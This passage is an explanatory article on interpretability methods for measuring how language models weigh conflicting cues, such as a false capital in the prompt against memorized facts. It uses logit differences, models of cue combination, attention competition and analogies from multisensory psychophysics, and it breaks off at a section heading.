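# Graded conflict experiments for weighing competing pathways in a model

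## What a graded conflict experiment measures

A language model can often reach an answer by more than one internal route. A graded conflict experiment measures how much each route influences the answer. The experimenter writes an input in which two sources of information favour different answers, strengthens or weakens one source in steps, and records how the model's answer shifts. The method is part of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, and its logic comes from older work on how people combine sight and touch.

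A prompt can assert that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave several models prompts of this form, pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. A model that answers "Warsaw" has recalled a fact from its training, while one that answers "London" has copied a word from the prompt. Someone who uses the prompt to correct an outdated fact wants the model to copy, but someone worried about false text slipped into a prompt wants it to recall.

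A cue is any part of the input that favours one answer. Here the false statement is the cue for London, and the word "Poland" in the question is the cue for Warsaw. A pathway, or route, is the chain of internal computation that carries a cue's influence to the output. A conflict prompt is an input whose cues favour different answers.

### From scores to odds

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, for that token coming next. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. That total is the same for London and for Warsaw, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

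P(London) / P(Warsaw) = e^(logit of London − logit of Warsaw)

The exponent is the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds. When it is 0, the two cities are equally likely. At +1, London is about 2.7 times as likely as Warsaw, and at +3, about 20 times as likely.

A win rate is a cruder measure. It is the share of conflict prompts on which the model gives the answer that a cue favours, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The experimenter must also decide how to count answers that name neither city. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 models and counted wins in two ways. One method searched ten tokens of generated text for either city, and the other compared the probabilities of the two cities directly. The two counts agreed closely on how often the memorized answer won (a correlation of 0.98) but less well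 on how often the answer from the prompt won (0.73), mainly because the generated text sometimes named a third city.

Probabilities also have a drawback, because the same change in the logit difference moves them less when they are near 0 or 1. If London and Warsaw are the only serious candidates, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 lifts London from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 5 lifts London only from 98% to 99%. The choice of scale can also change conclusions about a model's internals. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one token position in GPT-2 XL looked considerably more important for recalling facts on the probability scale than on the logit scale.

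### Routes inside the network

The logit scale also suits the way these models work. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as carrying a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Some of these additions come from attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The model then computes its logits from the final sum.

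This makes it possible to calculate how far a single head's output pushes the logits of London and Warsaw apart. Yu and colleagues did so and found some heads that consistently pushed towards the memorized city and others that pushed towards the city in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used similar tools to follow recall and copying through the layers. Earlier research had mostly studied these two mechanisms one at a time.

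The influences of two cues need not add up, even though everything in the residual stream does, so whether they add is an empirical question. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that each later layer responds non-linearly to what earlier layers wrote, so a change made early on can alter every later contribution.

Researchers can also change a route directly. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero. An interchange intervention is more selective. It replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition. With the Poland prompt, an experimenter could run the model on a version that names Oslo, save the output of one head, and insert it into the run that names London. If the odds then move from London towards Oslo, that head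 carries the content of the statement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that removing a component can understate its importance, because "backup" heads sometimes take over part of its function. In one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

### Why one prompt is not enough

Suppose that a model answers "London" on 70% of such prompts. The copying route may carry a lot of weight. Or the model may barely remember Poland's capital, so that even a feeble copying route wins. Or it may lean towards "London" whatever the prompt contains, perhaps because the word is so common. (The lean need not run that way. Yu and colleagues found that models copied common cities less often than rare ones.)

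The invented numbers below describe one hypothetical model for each explanation. Each entry is the logit for London minus the logit for Warsaw. Where both cues are present, the corresponding share of London answers is in brackets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all prompts are alike, that the model picks between the two cities at random according to their odds, and that the effects of the cues add.

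| Cues present | Strong copying | Weak memory | Lean to London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Memory only | −2.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Statement only | +3.00 | +1.00 | +3.00 |
| Both | +0.85 (70%) | +0.85 (70%) | +0.85 (70%) |
| Both, statement twice as strong | +3.85 (98%) | +1.85 (86%) | +1.85 (86%) |
| Both, memory twice as strong | −1.30 (21%) | +0.70 (67%) | −1.30 (21%) |
| Statement strength at the crossover point | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

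The three models are indistinguishable on the ordinary conflict prompt. Doubling the strength of the statement changes the strong copier's logit difference by 3 logits and that of the other two by 1. This slope, the change in the logit difference per unit of a cue's strength, is the cue's weight. The weak-memory and London-leaning models still behave identically, however finely the experimenter grades the statement. They differ only when memory varies as well, because the London-leaning model then shifts to Warsaw while the weak-memory model hardly changes. The top row shows the offset, the preference that remains when neither cue is present.

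The bottom row gives the crossover point, the cue setting at which both answers are equally likely. It is useful because it puts two different cues on one scale, showing how strong the statement must be to cancel a memory of a given strength. More weight on the memory, less weight on the statement, or a bias towards Warsaw would each raise the crossover point, so you also need the slopes to infer anything about the weights.

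This kind of confusion occurs in real data. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models an image and a text that disagreed. By raw win rate, Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. Much of that difference came from Qwen2-VL being better at reading these particular images. When they plotted each model's choices against its uncertainty about the image alone and the text alone, Qwen2.5-VL's crossover point lay further towards the image.

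### What experimenters vary

Strength is the most general thing to grade, though what counts as strength depends on the cue. For memory, a common indirect measure of strength is how popular or frequently mentioned the fact is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that in five models, each unit of log-popularity reduced the odds of following the prompt by 31 to 40%. That is a slope of −0.38 to −0.50 in log-odds, which is a weight in the sense used here, estimated from many prompts.

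Position is easier to control. Fouilhé and colleagues added a passage about plant cells to the Poland-style prompt and placed the false statement before the passage, in the middle of it, or after it, right next to the question. To vary repetition, they wrote the statement one, two, four or eight times in a row.

A weight per copy and a weight per unit of log-popularity have different units, so the claim that copying counts for more than recall has no meaning until someone specifies the range over which each cue varies.

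### The single-cue baseline

Interpreting any of these curves requires a single-cue baseline, which is the model's preference between the two answers when only one of the cues is present. Fouilhé and colleagues found that their smaller models almost never gave a book's correct author when the prompt contained a false statement about it. This doesn't show that copying overrode recall, because the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models (an openly published family) of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time even without the false statement. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more when nothing contradicted them, so the conflict prompts did test copying against recall.

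A good baseline differs from the conflict prompt in only one way. Fouilhé and colleagues measured recall of capitals with an unfinished sentence ("The capital of Poland is"), but their main conflict test used a question and an answer slot. They also found that rewording the question alone could shift the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Their baseline therefore shows that the memory exists, but it is a poor guide to how strongly that memory influences the answer in the conflict prompt.

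*Beyond Text Following* (2026), a study of models that take in sound, has a tighter design. In one example, a recording contains a continuous alarm, but a written description implies there is none. The study scores the candidate answers with the recording alone, then adds the description and scores them again, keeping the question and output format the same. A case counts as text overriding sound only if the recording alone favours the right answer and adding the text reverses that preference.

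Baselines also give a first indication of how cues combine. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how cues about a user, such as race and age, change a model's responses. The mixed prompt contained exactly the cues from the single-cue prompts. Together, the two cues shifted the response by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts. However, the paper did not measure this shift as a logit difference, and effects that add on one scale can easily combine to less than their sum on another.

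### Where the design comes from

Psychologists had the same problem in studying sight and touch. When people hold an object while looking at it through a distorting lens, they usually perceive it almost entirely as it looks, an effect called visual capture. This could reflect a fixed rule that vision overrides touch, or a weighted average in which vision happens to have most of the weight. Ernst and Banks (2002) tested the weighted-average explanation in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*.

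In an experiment by Ernst and Banks, four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through a pair of force-feedback devices. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. The smallest height difference people could detect, their threshold, was about 4% of the ridge's height by sight with a clear image and about 8.5% by touch. Adding noise to the dots in steps raised the visual threshold to about 20%. If the errors of the two senses are independent, the most precise combined estimate weights each sense by the inverse of its variance. With these thresholds, that rule gives vision a weight of about 0.82 when the image is clear and about 0.15 when it is noisiest.

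In the conflict trials, the seen and felt heights of a ridge differed by up to 6 mm, and observers compared it with ridges whose seen and felt heights were equal. The height they judged equal to the conflicting ridge showed how far they relied on each sense. As noise increased, their judgements shifted from the seen height towards the felt one, much as expected from the single-sense measurements. Judgements were also more precise with both senses than with either alone, as expected if the observers averaged the two senses rather than switched between them. Testing at only one noise level could have suggested that the same observers relied only on sight or only on touch.

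The conflicts were small, and no observer noticed them. Ernst and Banks suggested that a larger discrepancy might lead people to discount one sense. Later models of perception therefore include a judgement about whether two signals come from the same source (reviewed in Ghosh and Butler, 2026, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*). The discrepancy between London and Warsaw is large. There is also no intermediate answer for a model to give, so the weights have to come from the odds.

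The original method needs almost no change when the answer is a number. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, positions and distances from text, from images and from both, and blurred the images to make them less reliable. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran a similar test on six models, but graded the text as well as the image. The models had to give the position of a marker, which the image showed and a sentence gave as a range. Between 39 and 78% of the answers, depending on the model, were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the image could therefore mean that the model blends the two cues every time, or that it copies the text on most trials and reads the image on the rest.

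Two rules could describe how a model settles such conflicts. Under additive voting, each cue shifts the logit difference by an amount that doesn't depend on the other cues. A weak claim about London would make Warsaw slightly less likely even if the model's memory of Warsaw were strong, and a strong memory of Warsaw would still reduce London's lead when London won. Under winner-take-all arbitration, only the strongest cue affects the output. A claim weaker than the memory would not change the odds set by memory alone, and once the claim was stronger, the strength of the memory would make no difference.

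## What additive voting and winner-take-all arbitration predict

Let D be the logit difference between answers A and B, positive when A is ahead, and b its value without either cue. Let eA and eB be the strengths of the two cues, and wA and wB their weights. Under additive voting,

D = b + wA·eA − wB·eB

Under winner-take-all arbitration,

D = b + wA·eA if wA·eA is larger than wB·eB, and otherwise D = b − wB·eB

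Each cue's contribution, in logits, is its weight times its strength. The additive and winner-take-all predictions for D differ by the size of the smaller contribution, so prompts in which both cues are strong are the most informative. An experiment in which one cue is always weak can't tell the rules apart.

A model could also use one route on some prompts and the other route on the rest, for reasons unrelated to the strength of the cues. The wording of the question might decide it, for example. If cue A's route settles a share q of the prompts, the overall probability of answer A is

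P(A) = q·σ(b + wA·eA) + (1 − q)·σ(b − wB·eB)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts a logit difference into a probability when A and B are the only serious candidates. This rule, called random routing, averages probabilities, while additive voting adds log-odds.

### Four prompts

In this example, b is 0, both weights are 1, cue A has strength 2 or 4, and cue B has strength 1 or 3. Each entry below gives D, with the probability of answer A in brackets. Random routing uses each route on half of the prompts, so D takes one of two values.

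| eA | eB | Additive voting | Winner-take-all | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 (73%) | 2 (88%) | 2 or −1 (57%) |
| 2 | 3 | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) | 2 or −3 (46%) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 (95%) | 4 (98%) | 4 or −1 (63%) |
| 4 | 3 | 1 (73%) | 4 (98%) | 4 or −3 (51%) |
| Interaction contrast in D | | 0 | 5 | 0 on average |

The interaction contrast is the effect of raising cue A when cue B is strong, minus its effect when cue B is weak. Under additive voting, raising A from 2 to 4 adds 2 logits in both cases, so the contrast is 0. Under winner-take-all arbitration, the same increase adds 2 logits when B is weak, because A is already the stronger cue. When B is strong, it adds 7 logits, because A becomes the stronger cue and D changes from −3 to 4, so the contrast is 7 − 2 = 5.

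Random routing also produces a contrast of 0 if the experimenter averages D over prompts, so a contrast of 0 doesn't prove that the cues add on each prompt. The average is b + q·wA·eA − (1 − q)·wB·eB, which is additive voting with smaller weights. The experimenter could detect random routing by looking at individual prompts, where D would cluster at two values with nothing in between. With cue B at strength 3, random routing would also keep the probability of answer A from exceeding 52%, however strong cue A became, whereas under additive voting it would approach 100%.

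The contrast under winner-take-all arbitration can also be negative. If cue A has strength 1 or 3 and cue B has strength 2 or 4, raising A adds 5 logits when B is weak and nothing when B is strong, so the contrast is −5. In a balanced design, where the two contributions cover the same range, the positive and negative contrasts cancel. A regression whose only interaction term is the product of the two strengths would then estimate that term as zero, even for a model that follows winner-take-all arbitration perfectly. It is safer to compute the contrast separately for each block of four cells.

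When b is 0, greedy answers can't distinguish the two rules. Greedy decoding always outputs the model's highest-scoring answer, so only the sign of D matters, and answer A wins under either rule exactly when cue A's contribution is larger. In the grid above, the winners are A, B, A and A under both rules, and testing more strengths of the same two cues would not reveal a difference.

A bias can distinguish the two rules if the experimenter knows its size. If cue A contributes 4 logits, cue B contributes 3, and the model leans towards B by 1.5, additive voting gives 4 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5 and answer B, while winner-take-all arbitration gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and answer A. The bias also affects the crossover point differently. Under additive voting, it raises the contribution cue A needs by 1.5 logits at every level of cue B, whereas under winner-take-all arbitration it raises that contribution only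 when cue B contributes less than 1.5 logits.

### Two cues against one

With a third cue, the model's answer alone can distinguish the two rules. Suppose that two cues favour A, each with a contribution of 2, and one cue favours B with a contribution of 3. Additive voting predicts A, because 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, while winner-take-all arbitration predicts B, because the strongest single cue favours B. The test works whenever each cue in the pair is weaker than the opposing cue but their sum is larger.

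There is a hybrid to rule out. A model might add up the cues for each answer and then let the larger total set the output alone. In that case the pair also wins, but by too much:

| Cues present | Additive voting | Winner-take-all among cues | Totals first, then winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue for A | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Both cues for A | +4 | +2 | +4 |
| The cue for B | −3 | −3 | −3 |
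| All three | +1 | −3 | +4 |

The second row matters as much as the last. If the second cue repeats the first, the pair may be worth only 2.5 logits on its own and would lose to a cue worth 3 logits even under additive voting. The pair's loss counts against additive voting only if the experimenter has measured the pair alone and found it worth more than the opponent.

Noise makes the test less conclusive when the result is a win rate. Psychologists met a similar problem with reaction times. In the race model, which Ghosh and Butler review, each sense reaches its own decision and the faster one triggers the response. People would react faster on average to a light and a sound together than to either alone, even if the brain never combined them, because when one sense is slow, the other may be faster. Researchers therefore test whether responses are faster than the race model allows.

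The same thing happens when cue strength varies. If each of the three contributions varies independently across prompts, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, then under winner-take-all arbitration with greedy decoding, one cue averaging 2 logits beats the cue averaging 3 on 24% of prompts. Adding the second cue raises that to 37%, because there are now two chances of an unusually strong cue. Additive voting would raise it to 72%. Since both rules predict an improvement from the second cue, telling them apart requires comparing the size of the improvement with each rule's prediction.

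### Smooth curves from hard switches

A collection of abrupt switches can produce the same gradual curve as a model that blends its cues. In a simulation of 100 prompts, the model answers B on each prompt until cue A reaches that prompt's threshold, and answers A from then on. The thresholds differ because some of the opposing memories are stronger than others. They sit at evenly spaced percentiles of a bell-shaped distribution (the logistic, with scale 1) centred on a strength of 3.

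Suppose 100 identical prompts follow additive voting, with D = eA − 3, and the model picks each answer at random according to the odds.

| Strength of cue A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching prompts that give A, out of 100 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |
| Chance of A on each additive prompt | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Switching and additive voting give the same average at every strength but different results on individual prompts. At a strength of 3, switching makes half of the prompts certain to give A and the other half certain to give B, while additive voting gives every prompt an even chance of either. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) likewise note that a smooth shift in models that read text and images could come from either switching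 to the more confident source or blending the sources.

To tell the two rules apart, the experimenter needs to measure D, not just the answers to single prompts, because with greedy decoding a model that adds its cues also switches answers abruptly when D crosses zero. If cue B contributes 3 and cue A's contribution rises from 2.9 to 3.1, D moves from −0.1 to +0.1 under additive voting. Under winner-take-all arbitration, D jumps from −3 to +3.1, and no setting of cue A produces a value in between.

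Averaging D over different prompts also hides these jumps. Suppose that cue B contributes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five prompts, and that the model follows winner-take-all arbitration. As cue A rises from 0.5 to 5.5 in steps of 1, the average D is −3.0, −2.5, −1.4, 0.3, 2.6 and 5.5. This curve bends upwards but shows no sign that D jumped on every prompt.

Smooth averages do hide abrupt changes in language models, although the best examples come from training rather than from conflicting cues. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the prediction error on individual tokens during training. The average error fell smoothly, but the error on a single token typically dropped from high to low over a short stretch, at widely different times for different tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found something similar for grammar, where a gradual rise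 in the overall score could hide several sudden improvements on particular kinds of sentence. In a conflict experiment, cue strength takes the place of training time, and the same remedy applies, which is to plot single prompts, or at least the spread of D across them, near the crossover point.

### Additivity depends on the scale

Whether two cues interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. In the additive grid, the interaction contrast is 0 in logits but 24 percentage points in probabilities, because raising cue A lifts the probability of answer A by 46 points when cue B is strong (from 27% to 73%) and by 22 points when it is weak (from 73% to 95%). Random routing is exactly additive in probabilities, whatever the cue strengths.

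Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment with two groups of items, tested after 5 and 20 seconds. Recall falls further for one group, and a researcher concludes that those items are forgotten faster. But recall is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, and the relation between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible relations. Under two of them, those items were indeed forgotten faster. Under another, both groups were forgotten equally fast, and under the last, the other group was forgotten faster.

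An interaction of this kind is removable, meaning that stretching the scale in some way that preserves the order of the results would make it disappear. A crossover isn't removable. If cue A favours one answer when cue B is weak and the opposite answer when cue B is strong, no such stretching will make cue A's effect constant. Removable interactions are common. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and judged only four to be clear crossovers.

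The winner-take-all grid is a borderline case. With cue A at 4, D is 4 whether cue B is 1 or 3. With cue A at 2, raising cue B from 1 to 3 moves D from 2 to −3. No order-preserving scale can remove this interaction, because equal values stay equal and unequal values stay unequal. This depends on the two values of 4 being exactly equal. If D were 3.9 with cue A at 4 and cue B at 3, a scale that stretched the gap between 3.9 and 4 enough would make the grid additive.

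Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a non-significant test doesn't prove an effect is exactly zero, and that tests near a ceiling have little power to detect small effects. The test of winner-take-all arbitration is near a ceiling on the probability scale, where a drop in D from 4 to 3.9 would hardly change a count of answers, but the drop would be directly visible in the logits.

#### What the order of the results can establish

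The theory of conjoint measurement deals with the general problem. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published it in 1964 (the economist Gérard Debreu had reached it independently in 1960). It asks when the order of the results alone is enough to show that two factors could combine by addition on some scale. Loftus gives an example of one requirement, double cancellation, with three levels of each factor:

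| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Row q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Row p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Suppose that, on some scale, every cell is the sum of a row effect and a column effect. The cell at r and b is higher than the cell at q and c (0.70 against 0.65), so r + b > q + c. The cell at q and a is higher than the cell at p and b (0.45 against 0.35), so q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling q and b gives r + a > p + c. This table satisfies that inequality, because the cell at r and a is 0.50 and the cell at p and c is 0.40. If the cell at p and c were 0.55, the inequality would fail, and no change of scale could make the table additive.

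Double cancellation can't rule out winner-take-all arbitration, because some rules that are additive after a change of scale come as close to it as you like. For example, take b = 0 and write x for cue A's contribution and y for cue B's. Let D be the eighth root of x⁸ − y⁸ when x is larger, and minus the eighth root of y⁸ − x⁸ when y is larger. On the four prompts this gives 2.00, −2.99, 4.00 and 3.95, almost the same as the winner-take-all values of 2, −3, 4 and 4. But if you raise the contributions and D to the eighth power, keeping the sign of D, the rule becomes subtraction. The order of the results can't settle the dispute, so the experimenter has to choose the scale beforehand and defend it.

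Log-odds are the natural choice here for two reasons. First, the model produces its logits by a sum over the final residual stream. Second, under Bayes' rule, if two cues are independent given the answer, the odds after seeing both are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for each cue, so the cues' contributions add in log-odds. Neither argument shows that a given model adds its cues this way, but they make additivity in log-odds a more meaningful hypothesis than additivity on a scale chosen after looking at the data.

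### A common unit for the weights

Data on strength and output determine the product wA·eA, but not wA by itself. For example, counting a statement's copies in pairs instead of singly doubles the estimated weight.

The single-cue baselines provide a common unit. Write D0 for the logit difference with neither cue, DA with cue A alone and DB with cue B alone. Cue A's contribution is DA − D0 and cue B's is D0 − DB, both in logits, whatever the cues are made of. The two rules then make predictions for the conflict prompt without any fitting:

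Additive voting: D = DA + DB − D0
Winner-take-all: D = DA if cue A has the larger contribution, otherwise DB

The additive prediction subtracts the baseline D0 once because DA and DB each already include it. Suppose D0 is +0.5, DA is +2.5 and DB is −2.5. Although DA and DB are equal in size, cue A contributes +2 and cue B contributes −3. Additive voting therefore predicts −0.5, and winner-take-all arbitration predicts −2.5. Someone who just added DA and DB would predict 0 and might mistake an exactly additive model for one that favours B.

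Neuroscientists use the same comparison for single cells. Ghosh and Butler describe work from 1986 in which Meredith and Stein recorded neurons in a cat's brain that responded to both light and sound. They added each neuron's firing rate for the light alone to its rate for the sound alone, and compared the sum with its rate for both together. Very few neurons matched the sum exactly, with some firing more and others less.

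After a mismatch of this kind, the experimenter can fit weights by multiplying each measured contribution by its own factor and estimating the two factors from conflict prompts. A factor of 1 means that the cue has as much influence alongside the other cue as it has alone, and a factor of 0.5 means that it has half as much. The two factors can be compared because neither has units. For example, if the model chooses between the two routes at random with equal probability when the cues conflict, and always uses the only available route when just one cue is present, the averages of D would give a factor of 0.5 for each cue.

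These factors also separate weight from strength. If a text contributes 6 logits and an image 2, and the model halves the text's contribution but leaves the image's unchanged, the text still wins by 1 logit.

### A model that contains both rules

Comparing the two rules is unfair if one has more freedom to fit the data. In the contest that Barua and colleagues ran between text and images, the additive rule had two fitted weights and the rule that followed the more confident source had none. Some of any difference in accuracy could come from the fitting. One way round this is to put both rules inside a single equation. The following is an illustration rather than an established model:

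D = b + g·wA·eA − (1 − g)·wB·eB
g = σ(k·(wA·eA − wB·eB))

The quantity g is a gate, which goes from 0 to 1 as cue A overtakes cue B. The number k controls how sharply it does so. When k is 0, g is one half whatever the strengths, and D is b + ½wA·eA − ½wB·eB. That is additive voting, with weights half as large as the symbols suggest. When k is very large, g is practically 1 if cue A is stronger and 0 if cue B is stronger, which is winner-take-all arbitration. With b = 0 and both weights equal to 1, the four prompts give:

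| k | A = 2, B = 1 | A = 2, B = 3 | A = 4, B = 1 | A = 4, B = 3 | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.19 | −1.66 | 3.76 | 2.12 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.98 | −2.97 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 4.90 |
| Very large | 2.00 | −3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

The additive rule and the winner-take-all rule each have three free numbers: b, wA and wB. The combined model adds a fourth, k. An experimenter can fit all four and check how narrowly the data constrain k. If every value from 0 to 5 fits about equally well, the experiment can't distinguish the rules, which is more useful to know than which rule has the smaller error. It is best to judge the fit on combinations of strengths left out of the fitting, because an extra free number can only improve the fit to the original data.

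The equation halves both weights at k = 0. If the experimenter takes wA and wB directly from the single-cue baselines, it will predict only half the additive value, and the fit will wrongly favour a larger k. The experimenter can avoid this by applying the equation to the baselines as well, with the missing cue's strength set to 0, and estimating all the parameters together. The fitted weights at k = 0 are then twice as large, which cancels the factor of one half.

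The fit should also use single prompts, because a set of hard switches with different thresholds would look, on average, like a gate with a small k, even though each switch has an infinite k. The model also has no setting that corresponds to random routing. Random routing gives an average D that is perfectly additive, so a fit to averages would return a k near 0. Only the two clusters of D would distinguish it from additive voting.

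### Competition inside attention

Everything so far has treated each cue's contribution as settled before the cues meet. In a transformer, the cues may already have affected each other. An attention head gives every position it can see a score, based on how well the content of that position matches what the head is looking for. It converts the scores into shares with a softmax, as Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, set out:

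share of position i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score of j) over all visible positions j

The head reads a vector from each position, multiplies it by that position's share and adds up the results. Because the shares sum to 1, the head can give one position a larger share only by giving others less.

Suppose one head copies answers from the prompt, and e^score is 4 for a statement favouring A, 12 for a statement favouring B, and 4 in total for the rest of the prompt. Full attention to the A statement would raise D by 6 logits, and full attention to the B statement would lower it by 6. Attention to the rest of the prompt would not change D.

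| Statements in the prompt | Share for A | Share for B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0 | +3.0 |
| B only | 0 | 0.75 | −4.5 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.60 | −2.4 |
| Two copies of A | 0.67 | 0 | +4.0 |

From the single-cue baselines, additive voting predicts 3.0 − 4.5 = −1.5 for the prompt with both statements, but the actual value is −2.4. The A statement now contributes 1.2 logits instead of 3, and the B statement 3.6 instead of 4.5, so the weaker cue has lost 60% of its influence and the stronger one only 20%. The head's output is still an ordinary weighted sum, and the statements compete only in the division that normalizes its attention weights, but the result looks like a mild form of winner-take-all arbitration. Two copies of the same statement also compete, with the second adding only 1 logit to the first's 3, so a two-against-one test needs a baseline measured with both copies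 present.

A larger gap between the scores gives the higher-scoring statement a larger share of the attention. If a head could see only the two statements, the share for A would be σ(score of A − score of B), the same function as the gate g above. Multiplying both scores by a constant above 1 would have the same effect as raising k, and a large enough constant would send almost all the attention to the higher-scoring statement. Neuroscientists have proposed a similar mechanism, divisive normalization, for neurons that combine information from different senses. As Ghosh and Butler explain, it divides each neuron's activity by the combined activity of a population.

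Mudarisov and colleagues observed this kind of competition with irrelevant text. They asked four models questions that depended on a single supporting fact, and kept the fact unchanged while increasing the background text from nothing to about 4,000 tokens. As the background grew, the tokens of the fact received less total attention and fell in the ranking of attention weights. Each background token became less likely to outrank a token of the fact, but more of them did so overall because there were so many more. A cue can therefore lose influence when the prompt gets longer, even if the extra text favours neither answer.

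Dropping a long passage to create a single-cue baseline removes the cue but also changes this competition. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length keeps the number of positions constant, but the neutral text may not draw the same amount of attention.

The division also affects what an intervention measures. If an experimenter set the B statement's contribution to zero after the softmax in the two-statement example, the A statement would keep its share of 0.20 and D would be +1.2. Hiding the B statement before the softmax would let the shares readjust, and D would return to the single-cue value of +3. Mudarisov and colleagues found that a similar choice mattered in practice. They removed all but the highest-weighted tokens from every head and counted how many had to remain for the model's predictions to stay nearly intact. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 could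 reduce that number substantially.

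## Repeating and moving a statement that contradicts memory or another source

The capital-city prompts show the effects of repeating a false statement, moving it or rewording the question after it. Fouilhé and colleagues tested their 31 models on 47,299 of these prompts, which pair 218 countries with the capitals of other countries. Each prompt contains the false statement and then a question in a fixed format ("Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"). The models range from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion.

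As with the book authors, some of the apparent copying in these results comes from missing knowledge. When given no false statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of the facts and the largest 53%, averaged over capitals, languages, authors and three other kinds of fact. But the two scoring methods can differ on which facts are missing. The small models that never generated a book's correct author still gave that author a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half the time. Guessing would also be right half the time, so this comparison doesn't show whether the models had a faint memory of the author or none.

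### Repetition

When Fouilhé and colleagues wrote the false statement twice in a row, every Pythia model gave the false city on 85 to 97% of prompts. Writing it four or eight times raised these percentages only slightly. The first column of figures below shows each model's starting percentage. Each figure is the percentage of 2,000 prompts on which the model gave the false city a higher probability than the true one.

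| Pythia model | One copy | One copy, negated | One copy, then 128 tokens of unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| 410M | 89 | 81 | 90 |
| 1B | 84 | 68 | 70 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 27 | 95 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 9 | 93 |
| 6.9B | 54 | 23 | 81 |
| 12B | 51 | 9 | 62 |

The three smallest models followed a single statement on at least 84% of prompts, so a second copy could raise that rate only a little. The effect of repetition is visible in the other four models, which followed a single statement on 29 to 54% of prompts.

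For the same reason, the plateau after the second copy is weak evidence about the effect of later copies. Suppose D, with London as answer A, follows a logistic distribution across prompts with a scale of 1 logit, and London wins on 97% of them. The win rate would rise to 98% if further copies added 0.5 logits in total and to 99.98% if they added 5, so a tenfold difference in their effect would change the win rate by less than 2 percentage points.

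The remedy is to report the mean and spread of D at zero, one, two, four and eight copies, keeping the question format the same. The differences between those means would show whether the second copy shifts D as much as the first. Fouilhé and colleagues already calculated a suitable quantity for other comparisons, the difference in log-probability between the first tokens of the two cities, averaged over 500 prompts. They traced it through the layers and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. At the last layer, this difference equals the logit difference between those tokens.

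An experimenter could also vary both the number of copies and the fame of the country. If the effects of copying and recall on D add, as in additive voting, a second copy would raise D by the same amount for a famous country as for an obscure one. The interaction contrast between copies and fame tests this, whatever the shape of the repetition curve.

A single copy also contains more than one cue, because it includes both the city's name and a claim about it. In the "negated" column, the prompt said that the capital of Poland is *not* London. Pythia-160M still chose London-type answers 97% of the time, so the city's name alone seems to be enough for that model. Pythia-12B dropped from 51% without the negation to 9% with it, so the meaning of the sentence mattered a great deal for that model. Repeating the statement repeats both cues. Fouilhé and colleagues negated only single copies, and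 repeating the negated version would show how much of the jump at two copies comes from the name alone.

### Position

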